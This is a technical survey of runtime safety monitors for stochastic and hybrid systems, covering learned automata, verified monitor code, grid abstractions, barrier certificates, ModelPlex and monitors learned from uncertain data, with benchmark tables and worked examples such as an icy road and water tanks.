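| Refuelling robot | 132 | 72 | 31 | 10 | missed alarms | 6 |
| Two robots, limited view | 385 | 325 | 288 | 9 | missed alarms | 80 |
| Landing plane | 128 | 32 | 394 | 10 | missed alarms | 1,257 |
| Snakes and Ladders | 101 | 4 | 489 | 16 | missed alarms | 1,439 |
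| Icy road | 3 | 2 | 8 | 3 | false alarms | under 1 |
| Icy road | 3 | 2 | 2 | 25 | false alarms | 1,246 |

The number of states in the model poorly predicts the time required. The icy road has three states, yet extending its horizon from 3 to 25 readings raises the time from under a second to almost 21 minutes. The time also depends on the monitor. ToVer needed 2 seconds to refute an early 23-state monitor for the landing plane and 59 seconds to find a missed alarm in a 203-state monitor from halfway through learning. Ruling out missed alarms in the final 394-state monitor took 21 minutes, because the search had to cover every possibility.

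The monitor for the icy road has two states in the last row because the benchmark uses a different state risk from the example above. The lowest risk at which it raises an alarm is 0.33, and the highest risk at which it stays silent is 0.10. These figures match a state risk calculated one step ahead, for which the correct monitor raises an alarm at every icy reading. At a horizon of three readings, L* produced eight states for the same task, probably because it had to treat longer traces as ones that should raise no alarm.

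The refuelling result is the most impressive. The published count of 10²² traces should probably be e²², or about 3.6 billion. Even with the smaller count, verifying a monitor on all the traces in 6 seconds is far faster than checking them individually.

For the icy road, enumeration would be faster than ToVer's search. There are only 196,417 traces of up to 25 readings, and a simple program could compute the risk of each within seconds, while ToVer took 1,246 seconds. If the counts are read the same way, the landing plane has about 440,000 traces of ten readings, so enumeration would probably be faster there too. These experiments therefore show that the search can be faster on some models, but not that it generally beats enumeration at short horizons. At a hundred readings, enumeration is infeasible, and the growth in ToVer's running time suggests that ToVer would fail as well.

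Learning takes longer than a single verification because the verifier has to check one candidate after another. Learning the refuelling monitor took 24 seconds and 16 equivalence queries, while the landing plane monitor took almost four and a half hours and 88 queries.

To save time, ToVer first tests each candidate on up to 100 random traces for each threshold and calls the verifier only if the candidate passes. Early candidates often contain mistakes that such a sample exposes at once, but they may be hard for the verifier to check. For Snakes and Ladders with a horizon of 14 readings, the verifier ran out of memory on a monitor with one state but took less than four minutes for each of the two checks on the correct monitor, which has 214 states.

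### What a gap between the thresholds changes

A gap between the lower and upper thresholds leaves the verdict on some traces open, but L* needs a definite answer to every membership query. Van der Maas and Junges therefore add a learning threshold and answer a membership query with an alarm if the trace's risk exceeds it. The verifier still uses the lower and upper thresholds. As long as the learning threshold lies between them, no counterexample can contradict an earlier membership answer.

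They compared a single threshold of 0.3 with a gap, using a lower threshold of 0.1, a learning threshold of 0.3 and an upper threshold of 0.35. All the models in this table have a horizon of ten readings, except the two robots, whose horizon is nine:

| Model (states) | Monitor states, no gap | Monitor states, gap | Learning time, no gap | Learning time, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing plane (45) | 81 | 74 | 3,541 s | 11,428 s |
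| Landing plane (128) | 394 | 156 | 16,014 s | 6,051 s |
| Landing plane (235) | did not finish | 554 | did not finish | 18,650 s |
| Landing plane (256) | 418 | 138 | 24,792 s | 14,361 s |
| Two robots, limited view (385) | 288 | 188 | 3,209 s | 2,511 s |
| Refuelling robot (132) | 31 | 33 | 24 s | 155 s |

Van der Maas and Junges summarise the benefit as monitors two to five times smaller, but their full results are more mixed. The gap cuts one landing plane monitor to a third of its size and makes it feasible to build another, which would otherwise exceed the limits of 24 hours and 15 GiB. On the smallest landing plane model, it makes the monitor seven states smaller but triples the learning time, and on the refuelling robot it produces a slightly larger monitor.

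The method's design explains the irregularity. L* always works towards the automaton for the learning threshold. The gap lets the verifier accept a candidate before L* reaches that automaton, but the method does not search for the smallest correct monitor. The final size depends partly on which counterexamples are found.

A gap between the thresholds also makes the alarms less consistent. The 156-state monitor for the landing plane raises an alarm on a trace with a risk of 0.13 but stays silent on another with a risk of 0.33. Both verdicts are correct under the definition, but a pilot might reasonably object to being told to go around only in the safer situation. The designer should therefore set the upper threshold at the highest risk that is acceptable without an alarm, and treat the lower threshold as a limit on needless alarms.

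### From the automaton to running code

The verifier's proof covers the automaton, but the onboard program needs separate evidence. *Correct-by-Construction Implementation of Runtime Monitors Using Stepwise Refinement* (Zhang et al., 2018) shows how to derive such a program together with a proof about its behaviour.

The method starts from a specification in SMEDL, a language for monitors that respond to events. A definition in the proof assistant Coq, which checks every step of a formal proof, sets out exactly which behaviours a SMEDL specification permits. A Coq library called Fiat is then used to turn the specification into an executable program through a series of refinements. Each refinement makes part of the description more concrete, and a proof shows that it adds no behaviour that the previous version ruled out. The final proof establishes that the specification permits everything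 the program can do.

This form of proof suits a specification that leaves some verdicts open, such as one with a gap between its thresholds. Zhang and colleagues also define a check on the text of the specification which ensures that the monitor always finishes its computation and always produces the same result from the same events. They have automated most of the proof work.

A derivation of this kind takes the specification as given. It can show that a program implements "raise an alarm after two icy readings", but not that two is the right number. Synthesis from an HMM establishes the right number. Engineers could combine the two methods, since an automaton is a list of states and transitions and should be easy to express in a language for event-driven monitors.

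One can also prove a general monitoring program correct once and then give it different specifications as input. *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2026) does this for a logic that can express deadlines and refer to individual objects in a stream of time-stamped events. The verified program uses a simplified version of the algorithm in MonPoly, an existing monitoring tool.

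*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* presents CopilotVerifier, a tool for the Copilot monitors that NASA uses. It checks each compiled monitor separately by comparing the monitor program with the C code that the compiler generated from it. The tool proves that the two start in matching states and that every step preserves the match, so both raise the same alarms at the same times. The proof for a single step of a small thermostat monitor consists of 44 goals, which an automatic solver handles.

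While testing the tool, its developers found several bugs in the Copilot compiler. In one, the C code gave the sign of zero as 1, while the language defines it as 0. The developers have since used the tool on monitors that NASA's Langley Research Center flew on drones to warn of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

Users of CopilotVerifier still have to trust the compiler that turns the C code into machine instructions, the tool's model of what the code means, and the functions that respond to the alarm, which must not overwrite the monitor's memory.

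This last stage is easier for an automaton than for a monitor that calculates probabilities. By default, CopilotVerifier proves only that the C code performs the same floating-point operations in the same order as the monitor program, not how far rounding has shifted the result. That limitation affects a monitor that filters probabilities in floating-point arithmetic, but a synthesised automaton needs only whole numbers. Engineers may still have to specify that the current state's number never falls outside the transition table, because CopilotVerifier does not derive such facts automatically.

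## Monitors for systems with continuous states

Filtering and the synthesis of finite automata both need a finite list of states. Positions, speeds and water levels can't be listed, because there are infinitely many values between any two. Simply rounding them invalidates the guarantee. Suppose a tank starts with 42 units of water and loses 4.3 units per step, which a model rounds to 4. After ten steps, the tank in the model still has 2 units left, but the real tank is empty.

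The look-ahead calculation still works in principle, with an average over a continuous range in place of the sum. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, prove that this gives the exact probability of staying safe. However, a computer would have to do the calculation for infinitely many states. They show that two practical methods, grids of cells and barrier functions, approximate it and can overstate the danger but never understate it. A third approach uses no probabilities and checks whether the running system still behaves like a model that engineers have proved safe.

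### Dividing the state space into cells

*Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) divides the range of each variable into intervals, which splits the state space into box-shaped cells. The paper's finite model has one state per cell and allows a move from one cell to another if at least one point in the first can move into the second. Points in the same cell may end up in different cells, and the model does not specify which of these moves happens. This makes the model an MDP (the paper uses the equivalent term "probabilistic automaton") that includes everything the real dynamics can do.

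The model also includes behavior that the real dynamics cannot produce. With cells one unit wide, a tank that loses 4.3 units per step drops by either four or five cells. If the tank starts between 50 and 51 units and gets no refill, it holds between 7 and 8 units after ten steps, but in the model it may hold anything from 0 to 11. Smaller cells generally reduce this error, but their number grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each variable into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cells for two variables and 10¹² for the six needed to describe a drone's position and velocity.

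The model represents sensor errors as probabilities. The researchers get these by simulating the system and counting how often the estimated state differs from the true one by each amount. The model checker PRISM then computes, for every cell s and control action u, the lowest probability G(s, u) that the system stays safe for the next T steps, however the open choices turn out. All this happens before the system runs, and the results go into a table.

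At run time, a state estimator such as a filter supplies the probability b(s) that the system is in each cell, and the monitor combines these with the table:

p̂ = Σₛ b(s) · G(s, u).

This is the formula for trace risk again, with 1 − G as the state risk.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, for every p,

P(safe for the next T steps | p̂ = p) ≥ p.

Among all the moments when the monitor reports 90 per cent, the system therefore stays safe at least 90 per cent of the time. The theorem has two main premises:

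- The abstraction is conservative, meaning that the real probability of safety is at least G(s, u) for every state and action.
- The estimator is well calibrated. When it gives a state a probability of 30 per cent, the system is in that state 30 per cent of the time.

The guarantee holds only on average over all moments when the monitor gives the same estimate, so the monitor may underestimate the risk of a particular trace. The theorem also does not limit false alarms.

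The researchers do not prove either premise for real systems. Their model of the dynamics is conservative by construction, but their model of the sensors reflects average errors in a simulation. It is often unclear whether raising or lowering the sensor model's probabilities would make it conservative. The proof also assumes that, given the true state, safety does not depend on the monitor's estimate. This seems doubtful if the controller uses the same state estimator, since a bad estimate then leads to bad control.

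The method was tested on two simulated water tanks, each holding up to 100 units and losing 4.3 units per step, with a controller that can add 13.5 units per step to one tank at a time. The sensors are noisy and occasionally report a tank as completely empty or full. The monitor estimates the probability that neither tank will run dry or overflow within ten steps. Dividing the water levels into cells one unit wide gives a model with 51,005 combinations of water levels and control settings. Checking them all took about 24 hours, with 50 copies of PRISM running in parallel.

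In 500 simulated runs of 50 steps each, 74 ended with a tank running dry or overflowing. The table compares three ways of using the precomputed probabilities. The calibration error is the average gap between the reported probability of safety and how often the system stayed safe. The last column gives the probability that the monitor rates a random safe moment as safer than a random unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

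| What the monitor looks up | Calibration error | Part due to overconfidence | Safe rated above unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single best estimate of the state | 0.0157 | 0.0082 | 0.828 |
| The estimator's full distribution | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.867 |
| The true state | 0.0129 | 0.0046 | 0.870 |

Using the full distribution cuts the calibration error to a sixth. Low calibration error alone doesn't make a monitor useful, since one that always reported the average safety rate would be almost perfectly calibrated. The last column shows that this monitor also distinguishes safe moments from unsafe ones.

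The row for the true state shows how the abstraction performs without sensor error. The researchers regard this result as strong evidence that the abstraction is conservative, although about a third of the error is on the overconfident side. They were surprised that the full distribution did almost as well as the true state, and they think this is because the distribution contains information about how well the estimator will perform in the near future. If they are right, safety depends on the estimate as well as the true state, and the proof's extra assumption fails for this system.

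Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues address the sensor model in a later paper, *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025). They study a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle in its camera images. For each range of distances, they compute a confidence interval for the probability of detection. They then widen the interval to allow for changes in this probability within the range, which they estimate from a fitted curve. If the curve captures these changes, the resulting bounds on safety hold with a confidence that the designer chooses.

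In a driving simulator, the car crashed in 330 of 500 test runs, and the computed bounds were consistent with this at every cell width. An earlier method without confidence intervals gave bounds that were wrong at every width. However, the intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 181,000 images as independent even though the images came from only 500 drives.

### Barrier functions as proofs

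A barrier function makes a grid unnecessary. It assigns a number B(x) to every state x so that three conditions hold:

- B(x) is never negative.
- B(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its current value.

Mathematicians call a random process with the last property a supermartingale, so B is called a supermartingale certificate. It proves that a system starting in state x₀ stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(x₀). If we hold the value of B fixed once a run becomes unsafe, its expected value never rises above B(x₀). The fixed value is at least 1 for every unsafe run, and B is never negative, so the probability of an unsafe run is at most B(x₀).

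For example, suppose that at each step, gusts of wind multiply a car's distance x from the centre of its lane by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and that the car leaves the lane at 2 metres. The expected next distance is x, so B(x) = x/2 satisfies all three conditions. Since B(0.2) = 0.1, a car that starts 0.2 metres from the centre stays in the lane forever with probability at least 0.9. This bound is close to the true probability, which is between 0.90 and 0.93.

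Barrier functions often give much looser bounds than this. If no suitable B exists, the designer can use one whose expected value rises by up to β per step. The system then stays safe for H steps with probability at least 1 − (B(x₀) + βH). Laurenti and Lahijanian describe a point that moves along a line in random steps with a standard deviation of 0.1. It starts within 0.25 of zero and must stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. A fourth-degree polynomial barrier found by optimisation gives a proven lower bound of 0.8275 on the probability of safety, but the true value is above 0.98.

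The simpler choice of setting B to 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere gives no useful bound. Near the edge, the point has about a one-half chance of leaving at the next step. β must cover this worst case and applies to all ten steps, even when the point is far from the edge, so the bound falls below zero. Laurenti and Lahijanian also prove that grid methods converge to the true probability as the cells shrink, a guarantee that barrier functions of this kind lack.

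If the equations of motion are polynomials, a computer can search for a polynomial B using sum-of-squares programming, which proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For other systems, researchers often train a neural network to serve as B. Training does not ensure that the conditions hold in every state, so the network needs separate verification. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) instead proposes testing the network while the system operates.

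### Updating a barrier bound with observations

If the sensors reveal the exact state, a monitor can evaluate B at each step and raise an alarm when the value is too high. With imperfect sensors, it needs the probability of safety given the observations. *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions* (Feng, An and Xu, 2025) computes a lower bound on this probability. The paper assumes that each observation is a region that certainly contains the state, such as "between 2 and 3 metres from the wall", and that the system would detect if it had already become unsafe.

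By the definition of conditional probability,

P(safe | observations) = 1 − P(unsafe and observations) / P(observations).

If p is an upper bound on the numerator and q a lower bound on the denominator, the probability of safety is at least 1 − p/q. The method works as follows:

1. Before the system runs, find an ordinary barrier function v. It limits the danger after the latest observation.
2. When an observation arrives, start from v and work backwards to the beginning of the run. At each time step, a state's new value is the expected value after its next move, or 0 if the state is unsafe or contradicts an observation made at that time. The highest value among the possible starting states is p.
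3. Repeat the backward calculation with the constant 1 in place of v. The lowest value among the possible starting states is q.

Suppose the car in the windy lane starts 0.2 metres from the centre, and a camera shows after two steps that it is more than 0.1 metres away. Before the camera reading, the possible distances after two steps are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.45 metres, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The reading rules out the smallest, so q = 0.75 and p = (1/2) · 0.075 + (1/4) · 0.225, or about 0.094. The bound falls from 0.9 to 0.875.

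The bound gets much looser if the starting state is uncertain. If the car may start anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3 metres from the centre, p is highest for a start at 0.3 (0.141) and q is lowest for a start at 0.1 (0.25). Together, these two values give a bound of only 0.44, although no single starting point gives less than 0.81. Computing the ratio separately for each starting point would avoid this loss.

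Feng and colleagues tested the method on nine systems with one to three variables, using a laptop. Finding v took 0.8 to 15 seconds. Updating the bound took at most 0.05 seconds with two observations, but 0.2 to 5.6 seconds with five, which would be too slow for a plane about to land. The table shows the bounds for four of the systems. In the last one, the aim is to reach a target before entering the unsafe region.

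| System | Variables | No observations | Three observations | Five observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotka | 3 | 0.504 | 0.784 | 0.963 |
| Oscillator | 2 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 0.873 |
| Van der Pol, first version | 2 | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.227 |
| Descent | 1 | 0.704 | 0.655 | 0.124 |

A high bound is reassuring, but a low one may only mean that the method is imprecise. In the descent system, as the paper's appendix defines it, the state starts between 0.8 and 1.2 and can never increase, so it cannot enter the unsafe region between 2.9 and 3.1. A perfect method would therefore find p = 0, but the published bounds imply that p/q was 0.30 before any observation and 0.88 after five. A monitor using these bounds would raise a false alarm.

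In *Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use barrier functions to check in advance whether the sensors provide enough information to locate the state. Their method also works without a grid. They consider pairs of runs that produce nearly the same readings, and their certificates can prove that, with a given probability, every state that fits the readings at the end of the run is within a chosen distance of the true one.

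### Checking that a run fits a proven model

The third approach starts from a proof that a model is safe and checks at run time whether the proof applies. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) extend their ModelPlex method to imperfect sensors. ModelPlex deals with hybrid systems, which combine continuous physics with a controller's discrete decisions.

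Engineers first write the model α as a small program that contains the controller's permitted choices and the differential equations for the physics. In differential dynamic logic, [α]S means that S holds after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩S means that S holds after at least one. To prove safety, the engineers find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every step of the model, and implies safety.

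If x is the previous state and x⁺ the current one, the monitor checks whether α has a run that leads from x to x⁺. In the logic, this is a ⟨α⟩ statement. The theorem prover KeYmaera X converts it into plain arithmetic and proves that each step is valid. At run time, the monitor only has to evaluate the resulting formula with the measured numbers.

Take a tank that holds at most m litres and a controller that sets the flow f at least every ε seconds. The flow can drain at most 1 litre per second, and it must not be able to overfill the tank before the next decision. If t is the time since the last check, the monitor's formula is

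−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f · t, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

Suppose the tank has a capacity of 10 litres and the controller acts every second. At 9.5 litres, the monitor rejects any inflow above 0.5 litres per second before the valve opens, and the fallback takes over. If the tank contains 5 litres and the inflow is 0.5 litres per second, but the level a second later is 5.8 litres instead of 5.5, the formula is false even though the tank is far from full. Water is coming from a source that the model does not include, so the safety proof no longer applies and the fallback should start draining the tank.

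As long as the formula holds at every step, the proof covers the actual run. Neither a grid nor a barrier function checks its own model in this way. The fallback can replace a bad control decision before it takes effect, and Mitsch and Platzer prove that this keeps the system safe. But when the physics departs from the model, the monitor detects it only afterwards. Their theorem for this case covers a fallback that acts from the last state that fitted the model, although by then the system has left that state. Designers therefore need a safety margin large enough to absorb one step of unexpected behaviour.

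For imperfect sensors, the extended method assumes that each reading is within a known amount Δ of the true value. The engineers must prove that the controller's decisions are safe for every true value within Δ of the reading. The monitor checks whether the model allows a change from some value within Δ of the previous reading to some value within Δ of the current one.

This check can miss a slow drift. Suppose another plane flies at a constant speed and Δ is 0.1. Readings of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 would pass the check, because each differs from the previous one by less than 2Δ. But no constant speed fits all three, because the true speed must be at most 0.6 to produce the first reading and at least 0.7 to produce the last. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a monitor that keeps a running interval of possible true values, which would detect the drift at the third reading.

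The method was applied to models of aircraft, trains, road traffic, a water tank and a ground robot, with 3 to 15 variables. When the models included sensor uncertainty, checking the safety proof and deriving the monitor took about 4 seconds for the tank and 32 minutes for the robot. The robot's final formula has 10,980 operations. In simulations of the tank with random disturbances, 94 per cent of the steps without an alarm actually fit the model. Some undetected deviations are expected, because a small deviation can look like sensor error.

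### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the three methods as their developers tested them:

| | Grid of cells | Observation-aware barrier functions | ModelPlex |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer must know | The dynamics and how often each sensor error occurs | The dynamics, the probabilities of disturbances, and regions that certainly contain the state | The equations of the physics and the largest possible errors |
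| Work at run time | Filtering and looking up a table | A backward calculation over the whole run so far | Evaluating one formula |
| Main reason for loose results | The model allows moves that are really impossible | The barrier function is imprecise, and p and q may come from different starting states | The controller must allow for the largest error at all times |
| Size of the examples | Two water levels plus control settings | 1 to 3 variables | 3 to 15 variables |

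Whether ModelPlex is suitable depends largely on the sensors. A fixed limit on the error suits a good speedometer much better than a camera that sometimes misses an obstacle completely, or a radar that merges several vehicles into one, as at LaGuardia. A limit wide enough to cover such errors would leave the controller with almost no permitted actions. A probabilistic model can include large errors and treat them as rare. It also lets the designer set an alarm threshold, whereas ModelPlex only checks whether the run fits the model.

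ModelPlex requires engineers to first find an invariant and prove the model safe, so its larger examples do not mean that it scales better in general. Barrier function methods are limited mainly by the search for the function. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) builds the conditions that a neural barrier function must satisfy into the function's training. This scales significantly better than earlier methods, but its practical limit is still around five variables.

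*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) deals with monotone systems, in which a higher starting state always leads to higher later states. If every state above an unsafe one is also unsafe, the number of simulator queries needed grows only in proportion to the number of variables. This condition holds for a tank that is unsafe only when it overflows, but not for one that is also unsafe when it runs dry.

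## When the model must be learned from data

Few systems come with a trustworthy HMM. Engineers can often list the states and work out which transitions are physically possible, but they have to estimate the probabilities from test runs or simulations. These estimates are uncertain because the number of runs is limited. A monitor that ignores this uncertainty may fail to raise an alarm when the risk is too high, but allowing for it causes more false alarms.

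### What uncertainty costs

Suppose that engineers don't know the chance of sliding off the icy road from a dry stretch, which is really 0.1. They make 50 test drives with an observer who records where the car actually is, and 5 cars leave the road at the first move. The estimate of 5/50 happens to be exactly right, but the engineers have no way of knowing that. Hoeffding's inequality gives them a confidence interval. If k of n cars slide off, the true probability lies within

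k/n ± √(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

and the chance that this method produces a wrong interval is at most δ. For δ = 0.05 and 50 drives, the margin is 0.19, so the true probability could be as high as 0.29.

That probability is also the risk of the trace "dry, icy". With a threshold of 0.25, a cautious monitor (one that never estimates a trace's risk below its true value) must therefore raise an alarm at the first icy reading. If 10 of 100 cars slide off instead, the upper limit falls to 0.24 and the monitor does not have to raise an alarm. Every car on this road gets an icy reading after the first dry one, so the extra 50 test drives prevent a false alarm for every later car.

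Better statistical methods can tighten the bounds without more driving. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) recommends replacing Hoeffding's inequality with tighter methods such as the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of successes. For 5 of 50 drives, the interval's upper limit is 0.22, so the monitor already need not raise an alarm. In the paper's experiments, such methods, combined with savings from the model's structure, cut the number of samples by up to a factor of 100.

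These limits cover one probability, but a guarantee for the whole monitor requires the intervals for all the estimated probabilities to be correct at once. The icy road has four probabilities to estimate. One is for the dry stretch, where the first probability determines the second, and three are for the ice. A simple way to keep the total chance of error at 5 per cent is to allow each interval a 1.25 per cent chance of error. The table shows the resulting upper limits on the chance of sliding off from a dry stretch.

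| Cars that slid off | Hoeffding, this probability only | Hoeffding, whole model | Clopper-Pearson, this probability only | Clopper-Pearson, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 | 0.292 | 0.325 | 0.218 | 0.253 |
| 10 of 100 | 0.236 | 0.259 | 0.176 | 0.199 |

With 50 drives, even the tighter method now narrowly misses the threshold. Real models have thousands of transitions, and test runs reach many of the relevant states only rarely.

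### Hidden Markov models with intervals

Skurka and colleagues build this uncertainty into the model. Their interval HMM has a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability instead of a single value. It represents every ordinary HMM whose probabilities lie within these limits, and the monitor uses the highest trace risk among these HMMs. If the true HMM is one of them, the monitor can't underestimate the risk.

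To compute the maximum, the method treats each uncertain probability as a choice of value within its interval, which turns the interval HMM into an MDP. It then applies the restart method, and the computation still takes only polynomial time. Because the restart method copies every state for each time step, the worst case may use different probabilities for the same state at different steps. The estimate can therefore be higher than the maximum for any single HMM, but never lower.

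The intervals come from a rule that Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, developed for systems with visible states. Each transition starts with an interval from L to U that covers nearly everything, such as 0.0001 to 0.9999, and a strength n, which says how many observations this initial guess is worth. If the system then visits the state N times and takes the transition k times, the new limits are

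L′ = (n · L + k) / (n + N) and U′ = (n · U + k) / (n + N),

and the strength rises to n + N. With a strength of 5, the 50 test drives give an interval from 0.09 to 0.18, which is much narrower than Hoeffding's. The full rule uses two strengths and switches to the lower one when new data conflict with the current intervals, so that the data count for more.

Common transitions soon get narrow intervals, while rare ones stay wide. Skurka and colleagues therefore direct the sampling to where the monitor is least certain:

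1. Sample some traces from the system, and compute the lowest and highest risk of each over all the HMMs within the intervals.
2. Stop if the average gap between the two is below a chosen limit.
3. Otherwise, take the traces with wide gaps and use the current model to guess which hidden states the system passed through.
4. Start new simulation runs from those states, update the intervals with the results, and repeat.

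This procedure needs a simulator that reveals the hidden state and can start from any state. Engineers can't easily put a real plane 50 metres above a runway with a vehicle in its way, so the learned probabilities will usually be those of the simulator.

### How the learned monitors performed

Skurka and colleagues compared their monitors with three alternatives. One was a plain HMM, with each probability set to its observed frequency. The other two did not model the system: a simple regression that predicts risk directly from the readings, and a neural network combined with conformal prediction, a method for calibrating predictions. The benchmarks included versions of the landing plane, the two robots and Snakes and Ladders, where the "risk" is the probability of reaching the last square within five moves. The researchers knew the true HMM for each benchmark, so they could compare every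 estimate with the exact risk.

On the smaller robot benchmark, which has 1,001 states, the plain HMM underestimated the risk of almost half the traces, mostly by a little. The interval HMM almost always overestimated it. The difference grew on an artificial benchmark with regions that sampling rarely reaches. There the plain HMM rated some high-risk traces as low-risk because its training data contained too few examples, while the interval HMM still had wide intervals and overestimated the risk.

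The interval monitors also stayed close to the exact monitor's rate of needless alarms. The regression could not reproduce the exact monitor's behaviour, and the conformal monitor was very inaccurate. However, these results are weak evidence about model-free monitoring in general. The researchers attribute the conformal monitor's poor results to its design, which assumes deterministic dynamics. The interval learner also had the hidden states in the training runs and a list of the possible transitions, which the other two lacked.

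The table gives the costs on the larger robot benchmark, with 2,161 states, traces of 12 readings and a look-ahead of 20 steps.

| Monitor | Time to learn | Time per risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain HMM | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Interval HMM with directed sampling | 110 s | 20 ms |
| Regression | 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| Neural network with conformal prediction | 345 s, on a graphics processor | 1.6 ms |

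Twenty milliseconds is fast enough for a sensor that reports a few times per second, even though the researchers had not optimised their code. Directed sampling halved the learning time on this benchmark. When the learner lacked some of the state variables, directed sampling matched undirected sampling after exploring about two-thirds as many states. It made little difference on a benchmark of a landing plane.

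The method performed poorly on larger models. On the largest landing plane benchmark, with 21,520 states, learning did not finish within 12 hours. On the next largest, with 10,760 states, every learned monitor was far from the exact risk. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped the learning too early and that the samples contained too few safety violations. Too few violations will be a common problem in practice, since violations are rare in any system that is nearly ready for use.

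### What the intervals guarantee

The monitor is cautious if the true model lies inside the intervals, so the value of the guarantee depends on how likely that is. Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples tends to infinity. This asymptotic guarantee gives no error bound for any particular amount of data, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives a finite-sample guarantee that holds for 50 drives as well as for 5,000. For the directed version, the theorem also requires a stopping limit of zero, so the learning never stops.

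The update rule makes this gap worse. It shrinks an interval's width to n · (U − L) / (n + N), so once there are many samples, quadrupling the data cuts the width to about a quarter. But it only halves the random error in an observed frequency, so the intervals become too narrow to cover that error. The table shows this effect on the icy road with a true probability of 0.1, the starting interval above and a strength of 5.

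| Test drives | Width of the interval | Chance that it contains 0.1 | Chance that it lies entirely below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.048 | 53% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 21% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 7% | 44% |

More data makes the monitor more accurate but less likely to be cautious. After 10,000 drives the typical error is about 0.003, which matters little unless a trace's risk is very close to the threshold. The monitor rarely underestimated risk in the experiments, probably because a trace's risk depends on many intervals and the monitor takes the worst end of each. These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the monitor is cautious. Meggendorfer and colleagues conclude that the update rule can't provide finite-sample guarantees, and *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) also states that the learned intervals aren't guaranteed to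 include the true model.

Confidence intervals would provide the missing guarantee if engineers divided the permitted chance of error among the transitions. The formula printed by Suilen and colleagues instead divides the width of the interval, which makes intervals narrower as a model gets larger and so invalidates the guarantee. Recomputing the intervals during sampling can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose the engineers make ten test drives at a time, recompute the interval after each batch, and stop once it looks good enough. Each interval has at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, but the final one may have a higher chance because the engineers used the data to decide when to stop.

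Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this mistake in most earlier work on learning MDPs from repeated samples. They replace the intervals with confidence sequences. A 95 per cent confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 0.95, all contain the true value, so engineers can check the intervals as often as they like and stop at any time. Their tool needs on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best, partly because it samples and analyses the model together. Skurka and colleagues' loop could use confidence sequences too. With a stated probability, its monitor would then be cautious on every trace, though the wider intervals would cause more false alarms.

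Probability intervals don't help if the list of states or transitions is wrong. Skurka and colleagues tested this by hiding some state variables from the learner. A learner that cannot distinguish vehicles driving towards the runway from those driving away, for example, averages over both, and more data only narrows the interval around that average. In the version of Snakes and Ladders with hidden variables, the interval monitor significantly underestimated the risk of some traces. A transition that the designer has wrongly ruled out is just as dangerous, because its probability stays at zero however wide the other intervals are.

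### Monitoring an unknown Markov chain

A monitor that can observe the system's actual state needs much less prior knowledge. *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues, 2020) considers a system with finitely many states, where the number of states, the transitions and their probabilities are all unknown. The monitored properties, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", concern the whole infinite run. A classical monitor can never decide whether this example holds, since an answer may always come later.

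Esparza and colleagues use a basic fact about finite Markov chains. With probability 1, a run eventually enters a group of states that it can't leave, and then visits each of them infinitely often. A monitor that detects repeated states can therefore guess which group the run has entered and check whether staying there would satisfy the property. If the run looks unpromising, the monitor aborts it and restarts the system. As long as runs that satisfy the property have a nonzero probability, the monitor restarts only finitely often, with probability 1, and the last run satisfies the property. This method suits software tests better than aircraft, because a landing can't be restarted after a collision.

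Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, turns the idea into a monitor that gives a verdict and a confidence score without restarting anything. LTL, or linear temporal logic, is a standard language for such properties. The monitor builds the Markov chain that makes the observed run most likely, using only the states and transitions seen so far. In this chain, the probability that the run will satisfy the property is either 0 or 1, so the verdict is no or yes.

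The verdict is wrong if the real system has an exit from the group that the run has not yet taken. Fischer assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least p. If the run has left each state in the group at least m times without taking such an exit, the confidence score is

(1 / (1 − p))ᵐ.

A score of 100 means the observed run is at least 100 times as likely under the monitor's chain as under any chain for which the verdict might be wrong. It does not mean the verdict has a 99 per cent probability of being right.

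Suppose a monitor on the icy road observes the car's true position, is given p = 0.1, and checks whether the car will keep returning to dry road forever. After "dry road, ice, dry road", the verdict is yes, with a score of only 1.11. This verdict is wrong because every car eventually slides off. Once the car is in the ditch, the verdict changes to no, and the score passes 100 after 44 further steps there. In general, the verdict is certain to become correct eventually, and the score then grows without limit, but nothing indicates when the verdict has become final.

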